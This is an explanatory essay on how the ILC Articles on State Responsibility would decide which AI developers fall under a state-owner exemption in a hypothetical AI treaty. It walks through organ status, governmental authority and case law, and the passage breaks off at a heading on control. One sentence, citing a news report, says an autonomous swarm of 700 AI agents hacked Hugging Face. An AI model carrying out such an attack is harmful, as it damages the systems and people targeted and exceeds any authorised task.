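# When Is an AI Developer's Conduct the State's Own? Attribution Rules in International Law and a State-Owner Exemption in an AI Treaty

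## What are attribution rules, and why might an AI treaty need them?

In international law, attribution means treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. A state can act only through people, so the law needs rules for deciding which people and which acts count as the state's. Soldiers and tax inspectors are easy cases, but companies are harder because a company can do a government's work while having private shareholders and its own legal identity. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts set up by the UN General Assembly, completed the standard statement of these rules in 2001.

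The rules could matter to an AI treaty that treats state and private developers differently. Suppose several governments agree to limit the training of the most capable AI models but exempt AI that states develop themselves, perhaps to protect military work. A private company then trains a model. A ministry paid for part of the computing power, government agencies are the company's largest customers, and an official told the company what to build in one training run. A phrase like "AI developed by states" doesn't settle whether the model is exempt. The company's own staff did the training, while the state supplied money, business and orders, and it is not obvious that these three should carry equal weight. The company's home government and a rival government would probably read the phrase differently.

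A clause of this general kind is a state-owner exemption: it releases AI development from some or all of a treaty's obligations because a state owns, runs or controls the developer. Drafters could define it by the size of the state's shareholding, or by a list of named institutions. They could also borrow existing law and write:

> This treaty does not apply to AI development attributable to a party under the ILC Articles.

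"ILC Articles" means the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, read with their official commentary. This version of the exemption, the attribution clause, is a drafting possibility and does not come from a treaty in force. It is appealing because the Articles are short, government lawyers already know them, and courts have applied the underlying rules for decades. The worry is that the clause would use these rules to decide who is exempt from a treaty, whereas the Commission wrote them to determine which state is responsible for a wrongful act. The commentary in the Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) describes them as "formulated for this particular purpose, and not for other purposes".

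### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its international obligations. In its 1980 judgment on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, first asked how far the acts were legally attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations.

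The steps are independent, so attributing a training run to a state does not settle whether the run was lawful. The Articles also set no general requirement of intent or damage; whether either matters depends on the particular obligation. For example, if a treaty obliges its parties to pass a certain law, a party that fails to pass it is in breach, and nobody has to show that the failure hurt them.

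The ILC Articles are built on a distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules impose obligations, such as not training a model above a certain size or not attacking a neighbouring state. Secondary rules determine whether a state has broken an obligation and what follows if it has. The Articles contain only secondary rules. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on keeping the two apart, and the commentary leaves the content of every obligation to the treaty or custom that created it.

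Whether an AI treaty needs attribution rules depends largely on how the drafters word the primary rule. They might write that no party shall train a model above some threshold. A claim against a party would then require proof that the training was the party's own conduct, so attribution would be central. Or they might write that each party shall ensure that nobody on its territory trains such a model. A private company's training run would then put the state in breach because the state's regulator failed to stop it. The regulator's failure is the state's own conduct, so nobody would need to attribute the company's conduct to the state. A treaty aimed at private AI companies would probably take the second form, and without an exemption it could work largely without attribution rules.

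The attribution clause makes a secondary rule part of the definition of what the treaty covers. Whether the conduct is the state's must then be decided before any question of breach, because the answer determines whether there is an obligation to breach. A government accused of a wrong normally wants to show that the company acted alone, but under this clause a government that wants its company exempt has reason to argue that the company's conduct is the state's own.

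### Private conduct and its exceptions

By default, international law does not attribute private conduct to the state. The International Law Commission considered the broadest alternative, which would attribute to a state the conduct of every person and corporation linked to it by nationality, residence or incorporation. According to the commentary, international law avoids this in order to limit responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. So a company's development of AI models does not count as a state's conduct merely because the company is registered and headquartered in that state and has all its engineers there.

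The commentary traces the rule to the Tellini case of 1923. Assassins on Greek soil killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations asked a commission of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. The jurists replied that a state is responsible only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue and try the criminals. The killings remained private acts, so Greece could be responsible only for its own neglect.

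The commentary's other example is the seizure of an embassy by private individuals. The host state is not responsible, as such, for their actions, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. This duty to take reasonable steps against harm by private actors is called due diligence. Because states have this duty, a finding of "not attributable" rarely ends an argument about responsibility. Under the attribution clause, the same finding would settle the question, and the company's work would fall inside the treaty.

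Separate incorporation does not protect a state either. Many legal systems divide the state into ministries, commissions and corporations, each with its own accounts and liabilities, but under the commentary, a state cannot escape responsibility by subdividing itself. Domestic law's classification of a developer is therefore relevant evidence, but it can be wrong for the purposes of international law.

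Three exceptions to the general rule bear most directly on AI developers:

- Under Article 4, a state answers for the official conduct of its organs, the persons and bodies that belong to its own structure at any level from the national government down to a local council.
- Under Article 5, it answers for a body outside that structure if its law has given the body elements of governmental authority (public powers that state organs normally exercise) and the body is acting in that capacity at the time.
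- Under Article 8, it answers for anyone who is in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct.

Of the three facts about the imaginary company, the official's order comes closest to the wording of Article 8. These articles don't mention funding or purchases, so those two facts could count only as evidence that one of the tests is met.

Article 11 of the text that the International Law Commission (2001) adopted would fit awkwardly in an exemption. It covers conduct that the earlier articles do not cover, if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". In a dispute about responsibility, this is a kind of admission, and states have little reason to make one lightly. In the attribution clause, it might let a government bring a favoured company under the exemption by declaration. A careful drafter would probably refer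 to Articles 4, 5 and 8 by number and leave out Article 11.

Drafters are free to be selective like this. By default, a state is not responsible for conduct that the attribution rules do not cover, unless it has given a specific undertaking or guarantee. But Article 55 allows states to agree on special rules that displace the general ones.

### The standing of the ILC Articles

The Articles are not a treaty, and no state has ratified them. Even so, they took decades to produce, as Paddeu and Tams (2022) describe in *Encoding the law of State responsibility with courage and resolve*. A League of Nations conference at The Hague in 1930 tried to codify the responsibility of states for injuries to foreigners, but it ended without a convention. The Commission began its own work in 1956 and took 45 years, five successive special rapporteurs (the members who prepare its drafts) and 34 reports to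 produce 59 articles. Progress came only after Ago moved the project away from injuries to foreigners and towards secondary rules in the early 1960s. James Crawford, the last rapporteur, guided the final version to adoption in 2001.

On 12 December of that year, the General Assembly took note of the Articles in resolution 56/83 and annexed them to it, but this did not make them binding. The Assembly has considered a convention roughly every three years since 2004, and it postponed the decision each time up to 2022. Paddeu and Tams report that Crawford saw an advantage in the delay, because the non-binding form allowed courts and governments to consolidate and refine the Articles in daily use, as part of general international law.

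The Articles draw their authority from that use and from the customary law they largely restate. Custom is consistent practice that states accept as law, and it binds them without a treaty. In 1999 the ICJ called the rule on state organs a "well-established rule" of customary character, and in its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia it treated the rule in Article 8 as custom too. Paddeu and Tams counted 38 ICJ decisions since 2001 that raised issues of responsibility. The Court cited the Articles in only 13 of them, but Paddeu and Tams find that its reasoning follows the Articles' structure and language even where it does not cite them. Some caution is still needed because the Commission described its work as a mixture of "codification and progressive development", meaning that parts of the text went beyond settled law in 2001.

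If the treaty's attribution clause refers to the ILC Articles, the relevant rules bind the parties for the purposes of that treaty, whatever legal force the Articles have elsewhere. Drafters would still have to specify what the reference covers. The Articles are a few pages long and abstract, and most of the guidance on hard cases is in the commentary and in court judgments, some of which disagree about how much state control is enough for attribution.

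### Identifying an actor and attributing its conduct

In cybersecurity, "attribution" usually means using malicious code, server records or intelligence to work out who carried out an attack, which is a question of fact. Legal attribution is the next step, deciding whether that actor's conduct counts as a state's. The commentary calls this a normative operation, which rests on criteria in international law and needs more than a causal link. It also quotes the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which required claimants to identify "the actors and their association with the State". Technical work can often identify the actors without establishing that association.

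*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that an autonomous swarm of 700 agents from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, in July 2026. Identifying the source of the attack does not make it an act of the United States, which would require a further finding under one of the Articles.

The other episode is more contentious. On 8 September three US agencies, among them the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. The agencies said the firms likely acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Even if it is accurate, awareness is a weaker link between a state and a company than instruction, direction or control.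 A government that knowingly lets a company carry on may have failed in a duty of its own, but that alone does not make the company's conduct the government's.

### Where talks between governments stand

The United States and China, home to the most capable AI models, have begun to talk about AI risk but have not announced a treaty. In May 2026, their presidents discussed an official dialogue in Beijing but did not formalise it. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), the first session took place in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

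Within a week the proposal had become an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both statements set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements do not disclose who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

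According to the same article, Bessent wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models". The phrase presumably covers models from private companies based in either country, and it is harmless in diplomacy. As a legal test, though, it would amount to attribution by nationality, which international law avoids. An exemption could not tolerate such loose wording, but an alert system can, because a warning about a private company's model is useful whoever is responsible for the model.

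In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account is less specific. It reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control at all times but does not mention military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

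These announcements do not exempt state-owned developers, and they do not yet impose many obligations that an exemption could cover. The understanding on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, which is state conduct on any view. Attribution would become a pressing question if the two governments went on to limit AI development, because private companies do much of that work, some with state funding and state customers.

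## When is an AI developer part of the state itself?

A developer that is part of the state's structure is a state organ, and under Article 4 everything it does in an official capacity is the state's conduct. The clearest example is a laboratory inside a defence ministry. Its researchers are soldiers or civil servants, the ministry pays for its computers, and it has no separate legal existence. The attribution clause would exempt all of the laboratory's official AI development, and nobody would have to check who had ordered each training run.

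Whether a developer is an organ of the state depends first on domestic law. Under Article 4, an organ "includes any person or entity which has that status" in the state's internal law, so a developer is an organ if the statute or decree that set it up makes it one. If that law is silent or denies the developer that status, the developer may still be an organ because of the word "includes". According to the Commission's commentary, this word prevents a state from avoiding responsibility for a body that in fact acts as one of its organs merely by denying it the label.

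Domestic labels can also mislead for innocent reasons. In some countries, "government" means only the head of state and the cabinet. In others, the police are legally independent of the executive, but international law still treats them as state organs. Elsewhere, a body's functions depend on practice as much as on legislation. A tribunal would therefore also look at the developer's legal powers and its relations with other public bodies.

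The level of government makes no difference to whether a body is a state organ. After the Second World War, a Franco-Italian commission held Italy responsible for carrying out its peace treaty even in Sicily, where the autonomous regional government had issued the decree in dispute. In the *LaGrand* case, about an execution in Arizona, the ICJ stated that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the international undertakings of the United States. A laboratory inside a provincial or city government is thus as much a state organ as one inside a national ministry, even if the constitution gives the national government no power over it. The attribution clause would therefore exempt regional laboratories that national negotiators had never heard of, a result they might not expect.

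The type of work does not matter either. Article 4 applies to organs that exercise "legislative, executive, judicial or any other functions", and the commentary expressly includes commercial conduct. If the ministry's laboratory sells subscriptions to a chatbot, the sales are acts of the state. This has limited effect in ordinary disputes, because a state that breaks a contract does not automatically break international law. It could matter a good deal in an exemption. A clause written with military work in mind would also cover the laboratory's consumer products, including any that compete with private models subject to the treaty. Drafters who wanted to exempt only military work would have to write that limit into the clause.

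Even informal guidance from a ministry to private companies is the state's conduct, as the commentary notes, citing a 1988 trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors. But what the companies do in response is their own conduct unless it meets one of the other tests.

### Conduct that breaks the rules

Under Article 7, an organ's conduct is still the state's "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions", as long as the organ is acting in its official capacity. In the leading example, the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. In 1898 the Spanish government defended such a rule on the practical ground that in most cases nobody could prove whether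 an agent had acted on orders.

The rule does not cover purely private conduct. In the *Mallén* case, a claims commission considered two acts by the same official and attributed to the state only the one in which he had abused his office. The general question is whether the person acted with apparent authority.

If the director of the ministry laboratory has permission to train a model of a certain size and trains one ten times larger, the training run is still the state's conduct. An employee who takes a copy of the model home and adapts it for a private business is probably acting privately. An employee who uses the laboratory's computers at night for that business is harder to classify, because they are using state resources for an unofficial purpose.

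When a state's responsibility is in dispute, Article 7 prevents the government from escaping it by blaming a disobedient official. In an exemption, the same rule would have the odd effect of keeping the director's oversized run outside the treaty even though the director's own government had forbidden it. That government could discipline the director under domestic law, but the other parties would have no breach of the treaty to complain about.

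### Public bodies with their own legal personality

Many public research institutes sit outside any ministry. Statutes make them separate legal persons that own property, hire staff and go to court in their own names. Arbitrators have classified similar bodies when foreign investors brought claims against states, including a claim against Poland over the conduct of a state agency for agricultural property. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reports in *PCA tribunal deemed acts of Polish agricultural property agency not attributable to Poland* that the tribunal noted the agency's separate legal personality and operational autonomy, and concluded that it was not an organ under Polish law.

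Another tribunal found that Ukraine's Taras Shevchenko University was not a state organ, even though the state budget supplied around 60% of its income between 2003 and 2006 and the country's president appointed its rector until 2007. The claimants had already dropped the argument, so the tribunal dealt with it in a sentence. Still, the result suggests that public funding and a politically appointed head do not make an institute a state organ.

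However, a body that is autonomous by statute may not be autonomous in practice. So a tribunal that finds a body is not a state organ under domestic law (a *de jure* organ) may still ask whether it is one in fact (a *de facto* organ), as the tribunal in the Polish case did. The test for a *de facto* organ comes from two ICJ judgments about armed groups.

### The complete-dependence test

In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contras, armed groups that were fighting the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua argued that the contras had no real autonomy, so all their offences were acts of the United States. In its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice asked whether the contras depended so heavily on the United States, and were so firmly under its control, that the law should treat them as an American organ.

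The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, the largest contra force. A former FDN leader testified that the CIA had chosen or approved the FDN's political leaders. Nicaragua pointed out that new American funding had preceded every offensive. The Court accepted that an offensive might have had to wait for the money, but did not infer that the United States had planned it.

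The Court found no clear evidence that the United States had actually exercised enough control "in all fields" to justify treating the contras as acting on its behalf. In May 1983 a congressional intelligence committee had reported that the contras were an independent force, and that the United States could control them only by stopping its aid. The Court considered that the threat of stopping aid showed only a potential for control.

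The evidence on dependence was also insufficient. Congress authorised no military aid after 1 October 1984, yet the contras kept fighting, so although American help had been crucial to them, they could evidently operate without that part of it. The Court thought the contras had been completely dependent in the first years of American assistance, but even for those years it could not tell how far the United States had used the power this dependence gave it. The test therefore requires both that the body be unable to act without the state and that the state actually run it.

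The International Court of Justice returned to the test in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). It had to decide whether the massacres at Srebrenica in July 1995 were acts of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, the state that later became Serbia. Bosnia argued that Yugoslavia had administered the officers of the Bosnian Serb army and paid their salaries until 2002. The judges accepted that Yugoslavia had paid some of them, but held that this did not make them Yugoslav organs. The president of the Bosnian Serb republic had appointed them to their commands, and they answered to the republic's political leaders.

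The Bosnian Serb forces were not *de facto* organs either. They could not have carried out their most significant operations without Yugoslav support, but the Court held that this did not amount to total dependence. It gave weight to disagreements over strategy between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leaders, as evidence that those leaders had "some qualified, but real, margin of independence". Paramilitary units such as the Scorpions did not meet the test because the Court had no material showing that they were completely dependent on Belgrade.

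The test exists to stop states from escaping responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence is "purely fictitious". But the Court stressed that findings that a body meets the test must be exceptional, because they require proof of a particularly great degree of state control. This caution makes sense because a positive finding attributes to the state everything the body does in that role. By contrast, the effective control test under Article 8 attributes only the operation that the state controlled.

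The test is very hard to meet, but in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found it met. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, it held that the armed separatists in eastern Ukraine had been *de facto* organs of Russia from 11 May 2014. It found that Russia had wholly devised the strategy and tactics behind all their hostilities, and had given them direct and critical combat support from the earliest stages. The ICJ had considered both points in 1986, in almost the same words, and had declined to make either finding about the United States.

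The judgment also shows that a finding about status can settle whether a state is responsible. A missile fired from separatist territory brought down Flight MH17, a passenger aircraft with 298 people on board, over eastern Ukraine. The judges did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired it, because, as Khachatryan (2025) explains in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, Russia was accountable either way.

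### What the test would require of a developer

These three judgments are about armed groups, so applying them to AI developers takes some inference. *Ortiz Construcciones y Proyectos SA v. People's Democratic Republic of Algeria* (2022), a case about a public body's dealings with a construction company, offers more suitable questions. Its published summary lists possible signs of complete dependence: core state functions, daily subordination to central government and no operational autonomy. The summary distinguishes these from ordinary state supervision and from a public-interest mission, and the tribunal had to consider whether either of those could be enough.

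For a public AI institute, daily subordination is probably the most useful of these signs. If a ministry approves each project, moves staff between teams and decides which models to release, the institute looks like the ministry's instrument, whatever its statute provides. An institute that chooses its own research, hires its own people and sends the ministry an annual report probably isn't an organ, even if nearly all its money is public.

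Relying on one government customer would not by itself make a private company part of the state. Under the reasoning of the 1986 judgment, a defence ministry that provided 95% of the company's revenue and could bankrupt it by cancelling the contract would have only the potential for control. A claimant would have to show that the ministry had used its position across the whole business, for example to choose the executives, set the research programme and decide which other customers the company could serve. A detailed specification for one model would not be enough, nor would proof that each training run followed a government payment. If the company had ever refused an important request from the ministry and stayed in business, that would be strong evidence against complete dependence, as the disagreements over strategy were in the Bosnian case.

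Private investors and commercial revenue make the test even harder to meet. Investors supply money that the state does not, and they usually have votes, board seats or contractual rights that limit what the state can order. Commercial revenue gives the company a way to survive if the state withdraws. A company with either could still meet the test, because the test depends on the company's real relationship with the state. But a company with outside investors would qualify only if their rights had little practical effect, its commercial income could not keep it going, and officials ran it day to day, which describes a front company better than an ordinary contractor.

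The answer can also change over time. The ICJ thought that the contras had been completely dependent at first but could not find that they remained so. In the Bosnian case, it assessed ties with Belgrade as they stood in July 1995, although they had been closer in earlier years. A start-up whose only funding was a state grant and which took daily orders from officials might pass the test, then fail it after raising private capital, so that only its early models would be exempt. If it raised the money halfway through a training run, the parties would need a rule on which date counts.

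A government that wants to exempt a private developer could pass a law making the developer a state organ, which would be easier than proving complete dependence. The word "includes" in Article 4 stops a state from denying that a body is its organ, but the Article has no similar safeguard against a state that designates a private company as one. A legislature could give a national AI company the status of an organ without changing its investors or managers. Other parties might call this a sham, but the text of Article 4 would support the state's position.

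If a government designated a company as a state organ, everything the company did in that capacity, including a cyberattack on another country, would become the state's own conduct under the general law of responsibility. Under Article 7, the government could not avoid this by arguing that the staff had disobeyed orders. This would probably deter a government from designating its whole AI industry, but perhaps not from designating a single important laboratory it wanted to protect. Drafters who use Article 4 would therefore be wise to require that a developer be an organ in fact as well as in domestic law.

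## When does a private developer exercise governmental authority?

A company can do part of a state's work without belonging to the state. The commentary's example is a private security firm whose employees guard a prison. The firm may have ordinary shareholders and patrol shopping centres, but when its guards lock up a prisoner or punish one for breaking the rules, they use powers that normally belong to the state. Under Article 5, that part of the firm's conduct is attributed to the state.

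Article 5 has three conditions. The body must not be a state organ, because Article 4 already covers all official conduct of state organs. The state's law must empower the body to exercise elements of governmental authority. And the body must be "acting in that capacity in the particular instance", so a tribunal has to examine the disputed act as well as the body's general powers.

If a law gives police powers to a private railway, the commentary attributes the railway's use of those powers to the state, but not its ticket sales or purchases of rolling stock. Similarly, an airline with delegated immigration powers acts for the state when it carries out immigration control, but not when it sets fares.

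Article 7 applies here too. If a private prison guard uses force that the firm's instructions forbid, the state is still responsible, provided the guard was acting as a guard.

The idea predates modern outsourcing. In its reply to the organisers of the 1930 Hague conference, the German government argued that it made no difference whether a state policed an area with its own officers or entrusted the job to autonomous bodies. The bodies it had in mind included private railway companies that were allowed to keep a police force.

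### What makes a power governmental

State ownership, whether full or partial, does not determine whether a company exercises governmental authority. Neither does the company's classification as public or private in domestic law, or its freedom from executive control. A company with no state shareholders may have the power to detain people, and one that the state owns outright may only sell telephones. A claimant under Article 5 also does not need to prove that the state controlled the act, since the body may have had full discretion over how to use its powers.

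A government's 60% stake in an AI laboratory would not by itself satisfy Article 5. A wholly private laboratory could satisfy it if a law authorised its staff to inspect rivals' data centres, but only for its conduct during those inspections.

The Commission did not define governmental authority because, beyond a certain point, what counts as governmental depends on a society's history and traditions. The commentary instead offers four indicators: the content of the powers, how the state confers them, their purpose, and how accountable the body is to government for using them.

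The tribunal in the Ortiz case applied these indicators in 2020. The claimant, a Spanish contractor, had built a prefabrication plant near Algiers and argued that Algeria had induced it to do so by promising it social housing contracts. Shearman & Sterling's *International arbitration team secures another award for Algeria* (2020), an account by Algeria's own lawyers, reports that the tribunal dismissed the entire US$46 million claim. The tribunal assessed content by separating sovereign powers from acts that any business could perform. It assessed conferral by looking for the legal instrument, which might be a statute, regulation, decree or contract. It assessed purpose by whether the goals were public or private, and accountability by the degree of public oversight. It also required the delegation to cover the type of act in dispute, so a public power in one field would not help a claimant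 whose complaint concerned another.

In most of the awards, the content of the powers has mattered more than the other three indicators. Many public companies have a public purpose and report to a ministry, yet tribunals have repeatedly found that such companies were acting as ordinary businesses.

### How investment tribunals have drawn the line

*Emilio Agustín Maffezini and the Kingdom of Spain* (2000), an award from ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment arbitration, concerns an Argentine businessman who set up a chemicals company in Galicia. SODIGA, a regional development company, took 30% of the shares and lent the venture 40 million pesetas at a preferential rate. When the project failed, Maffezini blamed SODIGA, and Spain replied that SODIGA was a private company. SODIGA was private in legal form, but it dated from 1972, when Spain was creating more than twenty such companies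 to bring industry to its regions. At the time of the dispute it was still changing from an instrument of state policy into a commercial investor, so the tribunal classified each of its acts as governmental or commercial.

Maffezini complained that SODIGA had given him bad advice about costs. The tribunal considered this advice commercial because many financial firms give prospective customers similar help. But it attributed to Spain a transfer of 30 million pesetas from Maffezini's personal account to the venture in February 1992. He had authorised his bank to make the transfer when a particular SODIGA official requested it, but nobody had settled the terms of a loan. The official consulted SODIGA's president instead of Maffezini and ordered the payment. The tribunal reasoned that SODIGA was carrying out government industrial policy, that it managed the venture's finances without charge,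 and that the banks followed its instructions largely because of its public role. Spain had to repay the money with interest.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the text the Commission adopted the following year. The award doesn't identify a law that gave SODIGA power over an investor's bank account, and it relies heavily on the company's public purpose. On that reasoning, a company that trained a model to advance a national AI strategy might qualify too. Alyoshin, Mazurenko and Yavnych (2026), in *Attribution of acts or omissions to the state*, caution that the award predates the ILC Articles and note that later tribunals have rejected a presumption of attribution based on state ownership.

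Those later tribunals have mostly asked whether a private party could have done the same thing. In *Jan de Nul v. Egypt*, two Belgian companies that had dredged parts of the Suez Canal in the 1990s accused the Suez Canal Authority, an Egyptian state agency, of misrepresenting the size of the job. They claimed US$80 million from Egypt and lost in 2008 (Vis-Dunbar, 2008, *Belgium dredging companies fail in arbitration against Egypt*). A private client can also mislead a contractor, and although the Authority had governmental powers, according to Alyoshin and colleagues the tribunal found its dealings with the dredgers essentially commercial.

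The tribunal in *Hamester v. Ghana* applied the same approach to prices. UNCTAD's *Hamester v. Ghana* describes a joint venture to renovate a cocoa-processing factory in Takoradi, formed by a foreign investor and the Ghana Cocoa Board, a company created by statute. The investor, a German company, later claimed that the Board had broken their agreement. Ghana News Agency's *Ghana wins arbitration dispute with German investor* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the tribunal held that the Board's acts relating to a 2001 price agreement were not attributable to Ghana. The tribunal insisted on examining "each and every act" and noted that the Board had negotiated the price at arm's length, whereas an officially imposed price would have been much better evidence of public power.

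Recent awards that found governmental authority involve bodies that could override other people's rights. In *Rand v. Serbia*, a privatisation agency used statutory powers to seize shares, and the tribunal attributed the seizure to Serbia. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkish law allowed the Savings Deposit Insurance Fund to take over shareholders' rights and liquidate companies. The tribunal in *Aljarallah v. Turkey* found that these powers were elements of governmental authority.

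In *Ulysseas v. Ecuador*, a state electricity body granted a company a licence to generate power and later seized and ran the company's power barge. Alyoshin and colleagues report that the tribunal classed granting the licence as governmental and the seizure as the ordinary behaviour of a contractual partner. Another tribunal might well have disagreed, since few customers can seize a supplier's power plant. The result suggests that even a forceful act can be commercial if its legal basis is a contract.

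### Is training a model a public power?

Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters on large amounts of data until it performs well. Private companies do this on their own account and sell access to the results, without needing any public power. By the test in these awards, training is therefore not an exercise of governmental authority. Neither the model's size nor its importance to national security changes this. Private shipyards likewise need no public power to build warships, though using one to stop a foreign vessel does require it.

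A government might answer that its society treats the matter differently. Suppose its law reserved the training of the largest models to the state and then entrusted the task to one company. The law would confer a specific right, for a public purpose and probably under close oversight, so three of the four indicators would favour applying Article 5. The fourth, the content of the power, would still be doubtful. In *Tulip v. Turkey*, a Turkish real estate trust received preferential treatment in obtaining building permits and buying land, and the tribunal held that these advantages gave it no authority over any object or person. An exclusive right to train models looks like a similar privilege, because it keeps competitors out but does not allow the company to order anyone to do anything.

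The government could even declare by statute that training is an exercise of governmental authority. Domestic law determines whether a company has received a power, but it does not settle whether that power is governmental. A declaration written to obtain an exemption would also have little basis in history or tradition.

An ordinary licence would be an even weaker basis. The commentary requires a law that specifically authorises conduct as an exercise of public authority, and it excludes laws that permit an activity as part of general regulation. This matters for an AI treaty because many governments would probably implement one by licensing large training runs. If a licence counted as empowerment, a company could leave the treaty's scope by obtaining the permission the treaty required.

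Some powers connected with training would count as governmental authority. For example, a law might allow a company to demand patient records from hospitals to build a medical model. The demands would be acts of the state, since an ordinary business cannot compel a hospital to hand over records. Training on those records probably would not be, because any company can train on data it already holds. The tribunal in the dispute over Poland's agricultural property agency made a similar distinction. The agency had leased out land under its statutory powers to manage state land, but it ended the lease as any landlord might, so Poland was not responsible under Article 5.

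### Does a procurement contract confer public power?

Governments usually deal with AI companies by buying from them. Article 5 requires empowerment "by the law of that State", which seems to rule out a contract, yet the commentary gives the example of prison guards who work for firms the state has hired by contract. The two are consistent if the contract only hands over a power that comes from law. The guards' authority to detain comes from a court's sentence or from prison regulations, and the contract determines who exercises it.

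An ordinary purchase does not give a developer governmental authority. If a tax ministry pays a company to build a model that flags suspicious returns, and tax inspectors decide which returns to investigate, the company has supplied a tool. The inspectors exercise the authority, and their decisions are the state's conduct under Article 4. If tax law instead authorised the company to issue binding assessments itself, those assessments would be the state's conduct, even if the company issued them through an automated system that no official reviewed.

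The distinction also matters for contracts that cover an entire field of government work. In *Unión Fenosa v. Egypt*, which concerned a gas contract made by Egypt's national oil company, the tribunal rejected attribution under Article 5 because the investor could identify no provision of Egyptian law that specifically authorised the company to make the contract in the exercise of public authority. The same objection would apply to a broad agreement to provide "AI services" to a government, however large the sum and however sensitive the departments using them.

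### Weapons and intelligence systems

Running a weapons or intelligence system for a state is much more likely to count as exercising governmental authority under Article 5, because state organs normally decide whom to attack and whose messages to intercept, and do so for public purposes. In *Stabil v. Russia*, paramilitary forces had seized petrol stations in Crimea. According to Alyoshin and colleagues, the tribunal found the seizures attributable under Article 5 because the forces had exercised governmental functions. If a law authorised a company to operate an interception system and select its targets, the interceptions would very probably be the state's conduct, and under Article 7 they would remain so even if the company exceeded its mandate.

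If military officers select the targets while the company's engineers keep the software running, the company is again a supplier. If the company selects targets because a ministry told it to, but no law gives the company that power, a tribunal applying Article 5 strictly would find the second condition unmet. Attribution would then depend on whether the state had instructed or controlled the company under Article 8. A law that let every business disable computers attacking its network wouldn't satisfy Article 5 either, because the commentary excludes general permissions for self-help and self-defence.

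Even when the company's operation of a system is the state's conduct, its development of the underlying model might not be, and the attribution clause is about development. The commentary's test is whether the conduct "relates to the exercise of the governmental authority concerned", which is arguably loose enough to include training a model solely for an interception system that the company will run. The commentary does exclude the railway's purchases of rolling stock, but rolling stock serves passengers, so the example doesn't settle how to treat equipment that a railway buys for its police.

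On one plausible reading, a company could exercise governmental authority by adapting a model for a system it is legally empowered to operate, but not by training the underlying general-purpose model, which might also be used to answer customers' emails and help students with homework. Drafters who wanted to exempt military AI built by contractors would do better to name that activity in the treaty, because an exemption based on Article 5 would leave most of the development work covered by the treaty.

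### Has outsourcing outgrown Article 5?

Some scholars doubt that the rule still fits the way states work. *Attribution in International Law* (2024), a chapter in a volume edited by Melissa J. Durkee, calls the Commission's rules underinclusive and says they are beginning to look outdated. States have moved functions in immigration, prison management and education to private actors, which reduces state control and may also reduce state responsibility. Meanwhile, power has become concentrated in state-owned enterprises, some of which now invest around the world. The chapter considers whether the default rules are flexible enough for both trends.

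AI could add to the first of them. An immigration ministry might buy a system from a company to rank visa applications, and its officials might approve several hundred of the system's recommendations an hour. In practice, the company's design choices would then determine who gets a visa. Article 5 would not cover those choices, because no law has given the company any authority. The applicant would still have a claim against the state, because the official's signature is an act of a state organ, but the claim would have to concern the decision or the ministry's careless use of the system.

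The Commission made Article 5 narrow on purpose. It was aware of privatisation, and its commentary mentions former state corporations that keep public functions after their sale and includes prisons and immigration control among its examples. Yet the commentary describes Article 5 as covering "a narrow category". Without the requirement of a specific legal power, a state could be responsible for the conduct of its caterers and software suppliers, and the general rule against attributing private conduct would be much weaker. Even under the narrow rule, a state that outsources a service keeps its duty of due diligence.

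This reply is persuasive for prisons, where somebody must have legal authority to detain people, but less so for services such as education. A state can contract out such services without conferring any coercive power, and societies differ on whether they are governmental.

Critics of Article 5 want states to answer for more of what their contractors do. If tribunals in investment or human rights cases adopted this broader reading, the AI treaty's attribution clause would exempt more AI contractors without any decision by the treaty's parties. Drafters could prevent this by tying the clause to the Articles and commentary as they stood in 2001.

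## How much control makes a private lab's conduct the state's?

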